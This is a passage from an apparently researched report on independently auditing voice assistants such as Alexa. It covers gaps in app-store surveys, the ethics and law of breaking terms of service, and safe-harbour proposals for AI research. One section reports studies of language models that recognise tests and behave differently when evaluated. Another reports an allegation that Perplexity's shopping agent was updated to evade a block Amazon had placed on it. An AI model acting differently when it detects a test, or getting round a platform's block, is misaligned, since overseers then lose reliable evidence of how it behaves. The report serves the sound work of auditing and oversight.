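The team collected at most 400 pages of listings per category and added skills from the store's recommendations. This probably found more skills than the category pages alone would have, but the crawl could still miss a skill that was neither near the top of its category nor recommended elsewhere. There is no way to tell from the crawl how many skills it missed.

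Lentzsch and colleagues created new accounts for their experiment on skills with the same name, partly because of rate limits. Dividing an experiment among accounts can distort the results, because Alexa may respond differently to each account, and a difference between accounts may then look like a difference between skills. The team avoided this by running every pair of skills on all three accounts, which required three times as many commands.

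Some gaps have causes other than a platform's restrictions. The same team tried to build a chatbot to talk to skills, but it couldn't reply before the conversation timed out. Instead, they searched store descriptions for mentions of personal data and opened the likely skills by hand. That method misses any skill that asks for a telephone number without mentioning it in the description.

### Linked accounts and the simulator

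*SkillDetective* left out skills that require a linked account, many of which control smart home devices. If the skills that Edu and colleagues linked by hand were typical, over 4 per cent of all skills collected personal data through linking. *SkillDetective* found that only about 1 per cent of skills in the general categories asked for personal data aloud, so its survey may have missed the more common way of collecting it. Nobody can tell how many of the linked skills break the rules without testing them, because collecting data through a linked account isn't necessarily a violation.

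The simulator creates a different kind of gap because researchers use it in place of a real device, which takes longer to test. An early draft of *SkillDetective* called its virtual device "fully functional", but the published version omits that phrase. The best support for using the simulator is still Le and colleagues' comparison with an Echo Dot, but that comparison predates Alexa+ and covered only what skills say once they are open. It can't show how often a real speaker misrecognizes a child's speech and opens something else.

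### Findings that are hard to check again

The *SkillDetective* team found that many of the skills flagged by Guo and colleagues no longer collected personal data. They could check this only because the earlier team supplied the skills' names. It is easy to tell when a skill has been removed from the store, but if a skill still opens and doesn't request personal data, either its developer has changed it or the first team made a mistake. Dated transcripts of the original conversations would usually show which.

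Supplying names on request protects developers from public accusations that may be wrong, but others then need the original team's cooperation to check a result. The *SkillDetective* researchers published their code and data, which helps others re-examine their judgements. For the Google actions, the published material is now the only way to do so, because the store no longer exists.

The restrictions also affect which studies exist. A researcher who drops a project after reading the terms publishes nothing about it, so the literature comes from teams that went ahead. Those teams can report how a block affected a survey in progress, but readers can't learn from their papers how many surveys were never started.

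### When a tester has to identify itself

Amazon's terms require automated agents to identify themselves, although it is doubtful whether the rule covers a synthetic voice. A company that knows which requests come from a tester can answer them more carefully than those from customers. It could also treat them differently unintentionally, for example by sending them to servers with different settings.

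*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) cites two discrepancies involving Meta. In one, scientists found inconsistencies in data the company had shared with them. In the other, critics reported that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during a study than before it. Neither case proves that Meta intended to deceive anyone.

The same paper proves that a company can always pass an audit if it knows which answers the auditor would find believable, because it can choose answers that are both believable and compliant. The proof assumes that the company can recognize every test question, which is the worst case for the auditor. For a voice assistant, this means that if testers publish a question set with its answer key, the company can correct only those answers. But other researchers need the questions to repeat the test. Testers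 could publish each set after using it and write new questions for the next round.

Even with private questions, an auditor who uses only a declared channel can't detect special treatment, however many questions they send, because a dishonest company can return exactly the answers that an honest one would. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues show this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since revised). The auditor needs a second source that the company can't recognize, such as the ordinary user interface. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface, which they could do only because they had access to both.

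Suppose a tester asks Alexa+ 200 questions through a declared script, asks the same questions by hand from an ordinary account, and scores each answer right or wrong. Generated answers vary, so even with equal treatment the two scores might differ for 10 per cent of the questions. Now suppose that the company's special treatment reverses the declared tester's score on 10 per cent of the questions. The expected share of mismatches becomes

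(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18.

The first term covers questions on which special treatment reversed the score and chance didn't change it back. The second covers untouched questions on which the scores still differed by chance. The tester should expect 36 mismatches instead of 20. A rule that treats 28 or more mismatches as evidence of special treatment would raise a false alarm less than 5 per cent of the time and catch this company about 94 per cent of the time. With only 50 questions and a similar rule, the chance of catching it falls to 41 per cent.

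Asking 200 questions by hand takes a little over an hour at 20 seconds each. This avoids the rules on agents, but it may still not count as personal use. The tester also has to measure the normal variation independently, by asking the same questions twice from ordinary accounts. If the company supplied that figure, it could report enough variation to hide the special treatment.

### Models that recognize a test

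A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if the company treats every account alike. Such changes may become harder to notice. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment testing indicates that several properties allowing people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Models can often tell tests from real use when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer closed models did better than older ones from the same company. These scores are probably an upper limit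 on how well the models detect tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes an assistant's answers, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit by Anthropic in which an automated judge classified 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts as containing a choice shaped by awareness of a test, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

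In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in practice. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one.

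This finding comes from models carrying out long tasks for users, not from voice assistants answering questions. If it also holds for voice assistants, a tester could disclose that a session is automated without distorting the results much, provided they don't reveal its purpose. Concealing the automation might not help much anyway, because a hundred neatly worded medical questions in a row look like a test. Questions in the words of real customers, mixed with ordinary requests, should be harder to recognize as a test.

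*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to have recognized the evaluation. The paper also cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The evaluator may therefore have been more cautious than necessary, but it could not have known that from the test alone.

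### The ethics of breaking the terms

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, sets out four ethical principles for computer research: respecting people, weighing harms against benefits, sharing both fairly, and respecting the law and the public interest. The two parts of the last principle can conflict, because a test that breaks a voice assistant's terms of service may still serve the public.

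The first argument for keeping to the terms is that researchers agreed to them to get access, and are more likely than other customers to have read them. Some of the rules also protect other people. Criminals use automated sign-in to try out stolen passwords, for example, so Google has a reason to block it that is unrelated to research. Skill developers, who never agreed to take part in a study, receive invented names and addresses, pay for the servers that answer the tests and may be publicly accused.

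There are also arguments for testing a voice assistant even when its terms forbid it. Customers can't negotiate the terms, and the company that writes them also decides whether anyone may examine the product. If researchers always obeyed, a company could keep outsiders from finding faults by forbidding them to look. Children who use a skill are affected by what it asks them but have no say in the terms. Researchers can also argue that they have no other way to get the evidence.

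Server load is the weakest objection in the cases studied here. *SkillDetective* recorded 518,385 replies over about a year. That averages one a minute across two of the world's largest technology companies and fewer than nine per app, which even a small developer would hardly notice. The load would matter more if a team ran hundreds of sessions at once, or if a test message made a person do something, such as prepare an order.

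The claim that automation is the only way to get the data usually gets too little scrutiny. A researcher estimating how many skills lack a medical disclaimer can read a random sample by hand, and so has little excuse for breaking a rule on automation. The excuse is much better when the goal is to find a few dozen skills that question children, because a random sample would probably miss most of them. Bypassing a specific block needs a stronger justification than running a script that a general clause might cover, because the company has already refused and the block may be protecting its customers.

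Researchers often describe these obstacles as engineering problems. The *SkillDetective* team lists Google's block among the tool's limitations and hopes to address them in future versions, while Lentzsch and colleagues mention blocked crawling and rate limits as part of their method. Wang, Baumann and colleagues are an exception, because they warn about platforms' terms. University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in research, so they may give little attention to a contract when a program interacts only with software. Conferences can ask for more, and USENIX Security, which published *SkillDetective*, has required papers to discuss ethics since its 2025 meeting.

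### Safeguards that reduce the harm

The most effective safeguards keep a test away from the public. The *SkillDetective* researchers submitted two skills that asked for good ratings, using an option that lets Amazon review a skill without publishing it. Amazon immediately rejected one of the two, which gave the researchers their evidence, and no customer could open either skill. This is safer than Cheng and colleagues' approach of briefly leaving harmless versions in the store.

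A team can also protect developers by using invented profiles, avoiding skills that place orders or summon help, and spreading out its requests, although a slower test leaves more time for the product to change. Checking flagged cases by hand is slow too, but the false alarms in Xie and colleagues' survey show why it is necessary before naming anyone.

The *SkillDetective* team and Lentzsch and colleagues reported their findings to the companies. Reporting before publication gives a company time to remove a dangerous skill, but it also lets the company change the evidence, so researchers should save their transcripts first. They should also decide in advance what would make them stop, such as a direct request from the company or a sign that real customers are affected. If a block ends the work early, a list of what remained untested lets readers judge how the results are likely to be biased.

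## Legal risk for researchers who break the terms

Researchers in the United States who audit a voice assistant through their own accounts are much more likely to lose those accounts than to face prosecution. A federal court ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms for research is not a crime under the main US hacking law, and the Justice Department adopted a similar policy in 2022. The company can still sue for breach of contract, though it may struggle to show that a few thousand questions cost it money. Legal risk is much higher for researchers who continue after the company tells them to stop, open new accounts to get around a ban, or break a device's security.

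### Who can act and what they must prove

The table covers US federal law and general contract law. The computer-misuse rows refer to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and states have their own computer-misuse laws.

| Risk | Who can act | What they must prove | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account termination | The platform | Nothing, if its terms let it end access at its discretion | Loss of the account and everything tied to it |
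| Breach of contract | The other party to the contract | A valid contract, a breach and usually some resulting harm | Damages or an order to stop |
| Computer misuse, civil claim | Anyone who suffered the loss | Intentional access without authorization, or beyond it, that obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year | Damages or an order to stop |
| Computer misuse, prosecution | The Justice Department | The same kind of access, beyond reasonable doubt, with no minimum loss | Up to a year in prison for a basic first offence, or five years if it was for profit |
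| Bypassing a technical lock | Anyone the bypass injured, or prosecutors if it was willful and for profit | That the person bypassed a measure controlling access to a copyrighted work | Usually $200 to $2,500 per act, or an order to stop |

Account termination is the quickest of these risks because no judge has to approve it. It can end a study by itself, since a team that loses its developer account also loses the simulator.

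A contract claim takes longer, and it is weak against a small audit because the company has to show harm. Companies can try to avoid this requirement by setting the damages in the contract. In 2024 X, formerly Twitter, added a charge of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or accesses in a day in breach of its terms. Courts generally enforce such a clause only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm. Amazon has switched to private arbitration, and arbitrators' decisions don't bind later courts, so it may take a long time to learn which of its restrictions are enforceable.

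### When breaking the terms is a crime

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to punish hackers. Its ban on "exceeding authorized access" was vague enough that prosecutors could treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime.

Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, challenged that interpretation. They wanted to create fictitious employers and job seekers on recruitment websites, which the sites' terms forbade, to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C. held that their plan would not violate the CFAA and therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. Of the American rulings, this one involves the purpose closest to that of a persona experiment, but other judges don't have to follow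 it because it comes from a trial court.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law for the whole country a year later. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access. People do so only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders, not when they have an improper motive for looking at something they are allowed to see.

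The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but it did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close the gate or whether a contract can too. This matters to auditors because a company might argue that its terms bar automated users from an entire service.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make devices or services safer. Checking whether Alexa gives accurate medical advice probably doesn't qualify, because a wrong answer isn't a security flaw.

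Another part of the policy is more useful to such a researcher because it directs prosecutors not to bring a case for exceeding authorized access merely because someone broke a website's terms. Its examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. But the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and the department can withdraw it.

### Scraping cases and the survival of contract claims

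hiQ, a company that predicted which employees were likely to resign, copied public profiles from LinkedIn. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington and other western states, held that this probably didn't violate the CFAA. Anyone could view the pages without a password, so there was no gate to pass.

hiQ still lost. In November 2022 the trial judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by paying workers who used fake accounts to view profiles. The judge left some of hiQ's defences for a trial, but the companies settled in December. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. It also accepted liability under the CFAA for using fake accounts to reach pages behind the login. Because hiQ agreed to that last point in a settlement, it isn't a ruling on whether fake accounts break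 the law, but it shows that a company can plausibly make the claim.

Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, failed in January 2024. The judge found that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit people from collecting public data while logged out. Meta dropped the rest of the case the following month. A researcher who copies public skill pages without signing in could make a similar argument, although Amazon says its Conditions cover anyone who uses its website. The argument doesn't help someone who tests an Echo, because the speaker works only with an account.

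X also sued Bright Data. A different judge dismissed its complaint in May 2024, partly because X was using contract law to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. Federal law governs copyright, and the judge held that a website can't create its own version through its terms. In November 2024 he let part of a revised complaint proceed, including claims that the scraping had impaired X's servers. Developers write most skill descriptions, much as users write X's posts, so the first ruling might help a researcher who copies the descriptions. It offers less help with scripted conversations, because Amazon's complaint would be about how the researcher used the service.

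### X's suit against a critic

In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported an increase in hate speech on the platform. X said the organization had breached its terms by scraping posts, and demanded tens of millions of dollars for advertising it had lost after the reports appeared.

A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. He concluded that X was trying to punish the nonprofit for its speech. The advertisers had left because of what the reports said, so X couldn't recover their spending as damages for scraping. X also failed to show technological harm that counts as loss under the CFAA. The judge struck several of the claims under a California law against lawsuits meant to silence critics. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

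The decision makes it harder for a company to bring a large contract claim over an embarrassing audit. If Amazon lost customers because researchers showed that Alexa gave dangerous advice, the loss would come from the finding rather than from the automated queries. Even so, the nonprofit had to defend itself in court for months, and not every state has a law like California's.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

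Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI search company, is the closest legal comparison for an automated audit account because, unlike these cases, it is about software that operates a customer's account at the customer's request.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. If, for example, the user asks it to find a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

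Amazon objected to the presence of Perplexity's Assistant and to its failure to identify itself. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon introduced a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released an update designed to evade the barrier within 24 hours of its introduction.

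Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and its California equivalent. It argued that trespass is still unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's demands bullying and a threat to users' choice.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies until the case is decided) against Perplexity. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes the main question as whether the user's consent was enough or Amazon also had to agree. The judge found that Amazon's refusal outweighed the user's permission. The Ninth Circuit then put the order on hold during Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

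On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously cancelled the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Amazon had met the $5,000 loss requirement but had not shown that Perplexity "accessed" its computers. The browser on the user's machine requests each page from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers communicate only with the Assistant. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. The California claim failed for the same reason.

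They also worried that a ruling for Amazon might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this risk arises because the same words of the CFAA apply in civil and criminal cases. Courts are supposed to resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused.

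The decision concerns only the meaning of "access" and how this particular Assistant works. It leaves open claims based on contract, harm to property and copyright law. In a footnote quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court adds that Amazon may still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users".

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If the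 allegedly misleading statement is about whether Perplexity's servers ever contacted Amazon's directly, it concerns the fact on which the August ruling depends.

That same weekend, Amazon began blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to stop it from shopping on Amazon. Customers who tried to use Muse there saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". An auditor whose script triggered such a message could no longer claim to be unsure whether Amazon's agent rules covered the script.

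### Where the comparison with an audit fails

The August ruling protects Perplexity because someone else was the user. Researchers who run scripts in their own accounts are the users, so by the same reasoning they access Amazon's computers themselves. They would need a different defence. For example, they could cite *Van Buren* and argue that Amazon gave them working accounts and that they used only what any customer can use. The judges' reluctance to expose shoppers to criminal charges would also help, but they did not decide whether a shopper who uses a forbidden agent breaks the law. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, raises this question.

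The comparison is closer when volunteers hold the accounts and a research team supplies the software. In the ChatGPT election study, 160 people installed an extension that submitted questions through their own accounts. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the volunteers would be the ones accessing OpenAI's computers, provided the researchers' servers never contacted OpenAI directly. That arrangement reduces the team's risk under the CFAA but leaves the volunteers responsible for any breach of the terms. The consent form should explain that volunteers could lose their accounts.

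Other differences favour researchers. Perplexity offered Comet to the public, while an audit may involve ten accounts and no real customer's data. Amazon had also told Perplexity to stop and then tried to block it. Most auditors have received no such warning, and a warning can change the legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA because it kept accessing Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had given permission. The Perplexity ruling distinguished that case without overturning it.

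Amazon could also claim that automated use interferes with its property. The California Supreme Court limited such claims in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), where a former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. The court held that Intel had to show damage to its computers or their operation, and that distress over what the emails said was not enough. Testing with a single loudspeaker is unlikely to cause such damage.

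### Copyright law and technical locks

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even without copying the work. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so the law can apply to someone who breaks into an Echo to read its code or encryption keys.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. One lets people bypass the locks on lawfully acquired devices to look for security flaws in good faith. It would probably cover a search for a fault that lets strangers listen through an Echo. It is less clear whether it covers a study of how Amazon uses what the Echo records, since a practice can be bad for privacy without being a security flaw.

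In the section 1201 rulemaking that ended in October 2024, researchers sought another exemption for studying bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused it after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own services, including terms and account bans, rather than from section 1201. An exemption would therefore not have restored a closed account or prevented a contract claim. The current exemptions expire in October 2027, and any new one for AI research would have to come from the rulemaking that decides their replacements.

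The refusal doesn't make ordinary questioning illegal, because asking Alexa a question doesn't bypass anything. Using a program to solve a CAPTCHA is riskier. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a federal judge in California found that Ticketmaster would probably win a section 1201 claim over software that got past its CAPTCHA to buy tickets.

### Britain, Germany and Portugal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorized, with a maximum sentence of two years for the basic offence. Prosecutors don't have to show any loss, and the act has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for security researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

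In Germany, people who overcome a security measure to obtain data not meant for them face up to three years in prison. In November 2024 the justice ministry published a draft bill that would have protected researchers who intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone able to fix it. The governing coalition collapsed that week, before parliament could pass the bill.

Portugal went further in December 2025, when it added an exemption to its cybercrime law. To qualify, researchers must be looking for vulnerabilities they didn't create, do no more than is necessary and immediately report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority. They may not seek financial gain beyond their normal pay or use methods such as phishing and malware. They must also delete the data they obtained no later than ten days after the vulnerability is fixed.

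All three countries have focused on security flaws. An audit of Alexa's news answers has no vulnerability to report, so even Portugal's exemption would fit it poorly. The auditor would usually have to argue instead that Amazon gave the account holder access, so no offence occurred.

In Britain and Germany, someone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research, even if a contract forbids it. This right could help a university team that analyses thousands of skill descriptions, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to give the team's crawler access.

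### Two disputes with Facebook

The best-known disputes between platforms and auditors ended without a court ruling. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanations for showing them. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop. They refused, and in August 2021 Facebook closed their accounts, which also cut off their access to its official tools for studying advertisements.

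Facebook said it had acted to protect privacy under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Within days, a senior commission official replied in a letter that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook did not restore the accounts in response. Neither the letter nor the researchers' public support gave them a right to an account.

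AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, had about 1,500 volunteers install a similar extension to study Instagram, which Facebook owns. Early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. At a meeting in May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms. AlgorithmWatch understood a remark about "more formal engagement" as a threat to sue. It ended the project in July because it couldn't afford a legal fight with a company of Facebook's size. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

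Even a weak legal claim can stop a small organization that can't afford to fight it in court. Publicly reported responses to voice-assistant studies include Google rewarding teams that reported faults in its store and Amazon disputing researchers' conclusions.

### A passive router

If a researcher captures an Echo's encrypted traffic at a home router, Amazon could close the account at its discretion, but it would have little basis for a contract claim beyond the rule on personal use. A CFAA claim would be very weak because the researcher doesn't enter Amazon's computers in an unusual way. Section 1201 is irrelevant as long as the researcher doesn't try to break the encryption.

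A researcher who breaks the Echo's security to read the data, as Schönherr and colleagues did with an older model, breaches Amazon's ban on tampering. In the United States, the researcher would also have to rely on the exemption for security research. If the exemption didn't apply and a court counted each speaker as one act, a researcher who unlocked ten Echos could owe between $2,000 and $25,000 in statutory damages.

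Recording people who live in or visit the house is another risk. Many countries and some American states restrict recording a conversation without everyone's consent, so a microphone or camera left running beside the Echo may cause more legal trouble than the router. Testing in an empty room avoids the problem.

### A scripted simulator

A team that uses a program to test thousands of other developers' skills in the simulator clearly breaches Amazon's developer agreements and can expect to lose its account. If Amazon also sued for breach of contract, it would have to show how much the test cost it, which would probably be very little at *SkillDetective*'s slow pace.

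The CFAA is a smaller risk than the clear breach of the terms might suggest. Amazon gives every developer access to the simulator, so the team, like Van Buren, would be using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Amazon would have a better argument if the program used web interfaces that the company doesn't offer to developers, as Le and colleagues did to switch skills on and off.

If Amazon suspends the account and the team opens another under a different name, the comparison with *Van Buren* no longer holds, because the team knows Amazon has revoked its access. *Power Ventures* then becomes the more relevant precedent, and the false name could be compared to hiQ's fake accounts. Using a program to solve CAPTCHAs so the survey can continue adds a possible claim under section 1201.

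### A loudspeaker with ten accounts

It is less clear whether an experiment like Iqbal and colleagues' breaks the terms at all. The researchers own the speakers, the accounts work normally, and Amazon's agent rules don't fit synthetic speech well. Amazon's strongest contract argument may be that using accounts for ten invented customers is not "personal" use. Amazon could close all ten accounts at once. If it did so halfway through the experiment, the team would lose the remaining data and the comparison between the personas and the control.

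The financial harm would be hard to find. Advertisers would have paid about $6 for all 20,210 advertisements in that study at around 30 cents per thousand views, which is close to the average bid for the personas. Most of that loss would fall on the advertisers rather than Amazon. Amazon might instead claim the cost of investigating the accounts, which would reach the CFAA's $5,000 threshold after 50 hours of engineers' work at $100 an hour. The ruling in X's case against its critic suggests that a judge may not count that cost unless the work responds to technological harm.

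Prosecution is unlikely under *Sandvig* and the Justice Department's policy, both of which deal with fictional accounts. The team can reduce the remaining risk by registering the accounts with real contact details and payment cards, so that only the interests are invented. It should also agree in advance with its university on who will answer a letter from Amazon and who will pay for a lawyer. Once Amazon has told the team by letter to stop, continuing with the same accounts is much riskier than starting the experiment was.

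## Permitted access and independent evaluation of consumer AI

Outsiders have no general right to run a large automated test of Alexa, Siri or Gemini for Home. Companies let some researchers test their systems, but they usually choose the testers, the version and the kinds of fault that count. Promises not to punish good-faith AI research are still rare and narrow. European Union law overrides terms that keep researchers from public data on the largest platforms. It will apply to ChatGPT's search function by January 2027, but it doesn't yet cover any voice assistant.

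| Route | Who decides | What outsiders can test | Scale | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | The company | Mostly security flaws | Enough to prove a flaw | Usually after agreeing a date with the company |
| Testing before release | The company, which picks the testers | A preview of the model | Days or weeks | Depends on the agreement |
| Safe harbour | The company sets the rules, and researchers choose their tests | Released products that the company lists | Depends on the rules | Yes, sometimes after a delay |
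| EU access to public data | The law sets the conditions | What a very large platform shows the public | Large, including scraping | Yes |
| EU access to internal data | A national regulator | Records the regulator approves | Set by the regulator | Required, free of charge |
| Official investigation | The regulator | Internal records and systems | Potentially the whole service | The regulator decides |

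### Bug bounties and researcher programmes

A bug bounty gives outsiders permission to look for security flaws and pays them for reporting what they find. A company can interpret "flaw" broadly, as Google did when it rewarded teams that reported faults in its voice-app store, but most bounties are narrower. The one Google opened for its AI products in October 2025 excludes jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and harmful content, which users are supposed to report through the product's feedback button. Apple offers up to $1 million for a serious flaw in its Private Cloud Compute servers, but this bounty doesn't cover wrong answers from Siri.

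The rules also limit how much a researcher can measure. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which allows only the actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. That limit is sensible for a security hole, which one successful break-in can prove, but it doesn't suit a study of how often an assistant gives bad medical advice, which may need thousands of questions. Anthropic also asks researchers not to disclose a flaw without notifying the company, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

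OpenAI takes applications from outside testers and commissions their work. Some of these testers contribute only five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. Ten hours is enough for 1,800 spoken questions at 20 seconds per exchange, but OpenAI decides which projects need testers. A separate programme accepts applications from researchers who study safety and misuse.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researcher access programmes often don't tell applicants they have been rejected. It also describes an impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps. That impression comes from informal discussions among people who already test AI systems, so it can't show how common favouritism is. But a company that chooses who evaluates it has a conflict of interest even if it treats every applicant fairly.

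### Testing before release

Google gave a small set of independent groups several weeks of black-box access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on its developer website. The groups specialized in subjects such as cybersecurity, autonomous systems and harm to society. Google paid them for their time, but they designed their own methods and wrote their reports independently. Some questioned the model by hand, and others built automated tests. Like developers on the site, the groups could turn the safety filters down or off, which helps to show whether a filter or the model itself is blocking a harmful answer.

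However, the groups tested the preview, not the final version Google released. When Google described the programme, it had not used outside groups to test its smaller Flash models. The results were useful to Google as an early warning, but they can't establish that the released model was safe, let alone a speaker that adds its own instructions and search tools.

Governments have similar arrangements. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with the centre. Its staff don't work for the developers, which removes one conflict of interest, but they assess the capabilities and security of unreleased models, so they are unlikely to find out how a finished product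 such as Alexa+ answers a parent's question about a child's fever.

### The case for safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from account bans or legal action. Longpre and colleagues propose a legal one and a technical one. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, treats their access as authorized under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waives any terms that would forbid the work. Under the technical one, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and offers an appeal if it suspends one by mistake. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

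The technical promise matters because a company can stop a study without suing anyone. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures, and it gave no warning or explanation. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Replacing accounts can cost hundreds of dollars.

Companies can reasonably object that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who used a model to commit fraud would have broken the rules and would not be protected. This answers the legal objection well but helps less with account bans, because a company may have to act before it knows who is using an account.

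For that problem, they suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers and give them traceable API keys. The institution would be responsible for any misuse. The company would not have to judge every applicant, but it could still choose only friendly institutions as partners.

Traceable keys are a poor fit for a consumer audit because they identify the tester, who may then get special treatment, and because they give access to the API rather than the speaker. An appeals process suits an audit of Alexa better because the researcher can start with an ordinary account and needs to identify it only if Amazon closes it.

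### Who has adopted one

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A promise with that condition gives little protection to someone whose findings embarrass the company. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large models on which other products run, offered comprehensive protection.

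A follow-up paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), covered what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It proposed standard report forms, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for sending each report to every company affected. The shared system is relevant to Alexa+, which runs on models from both Amazon and Anthropic, because a report sent to only one of them might never reach the people who could fix the fault.

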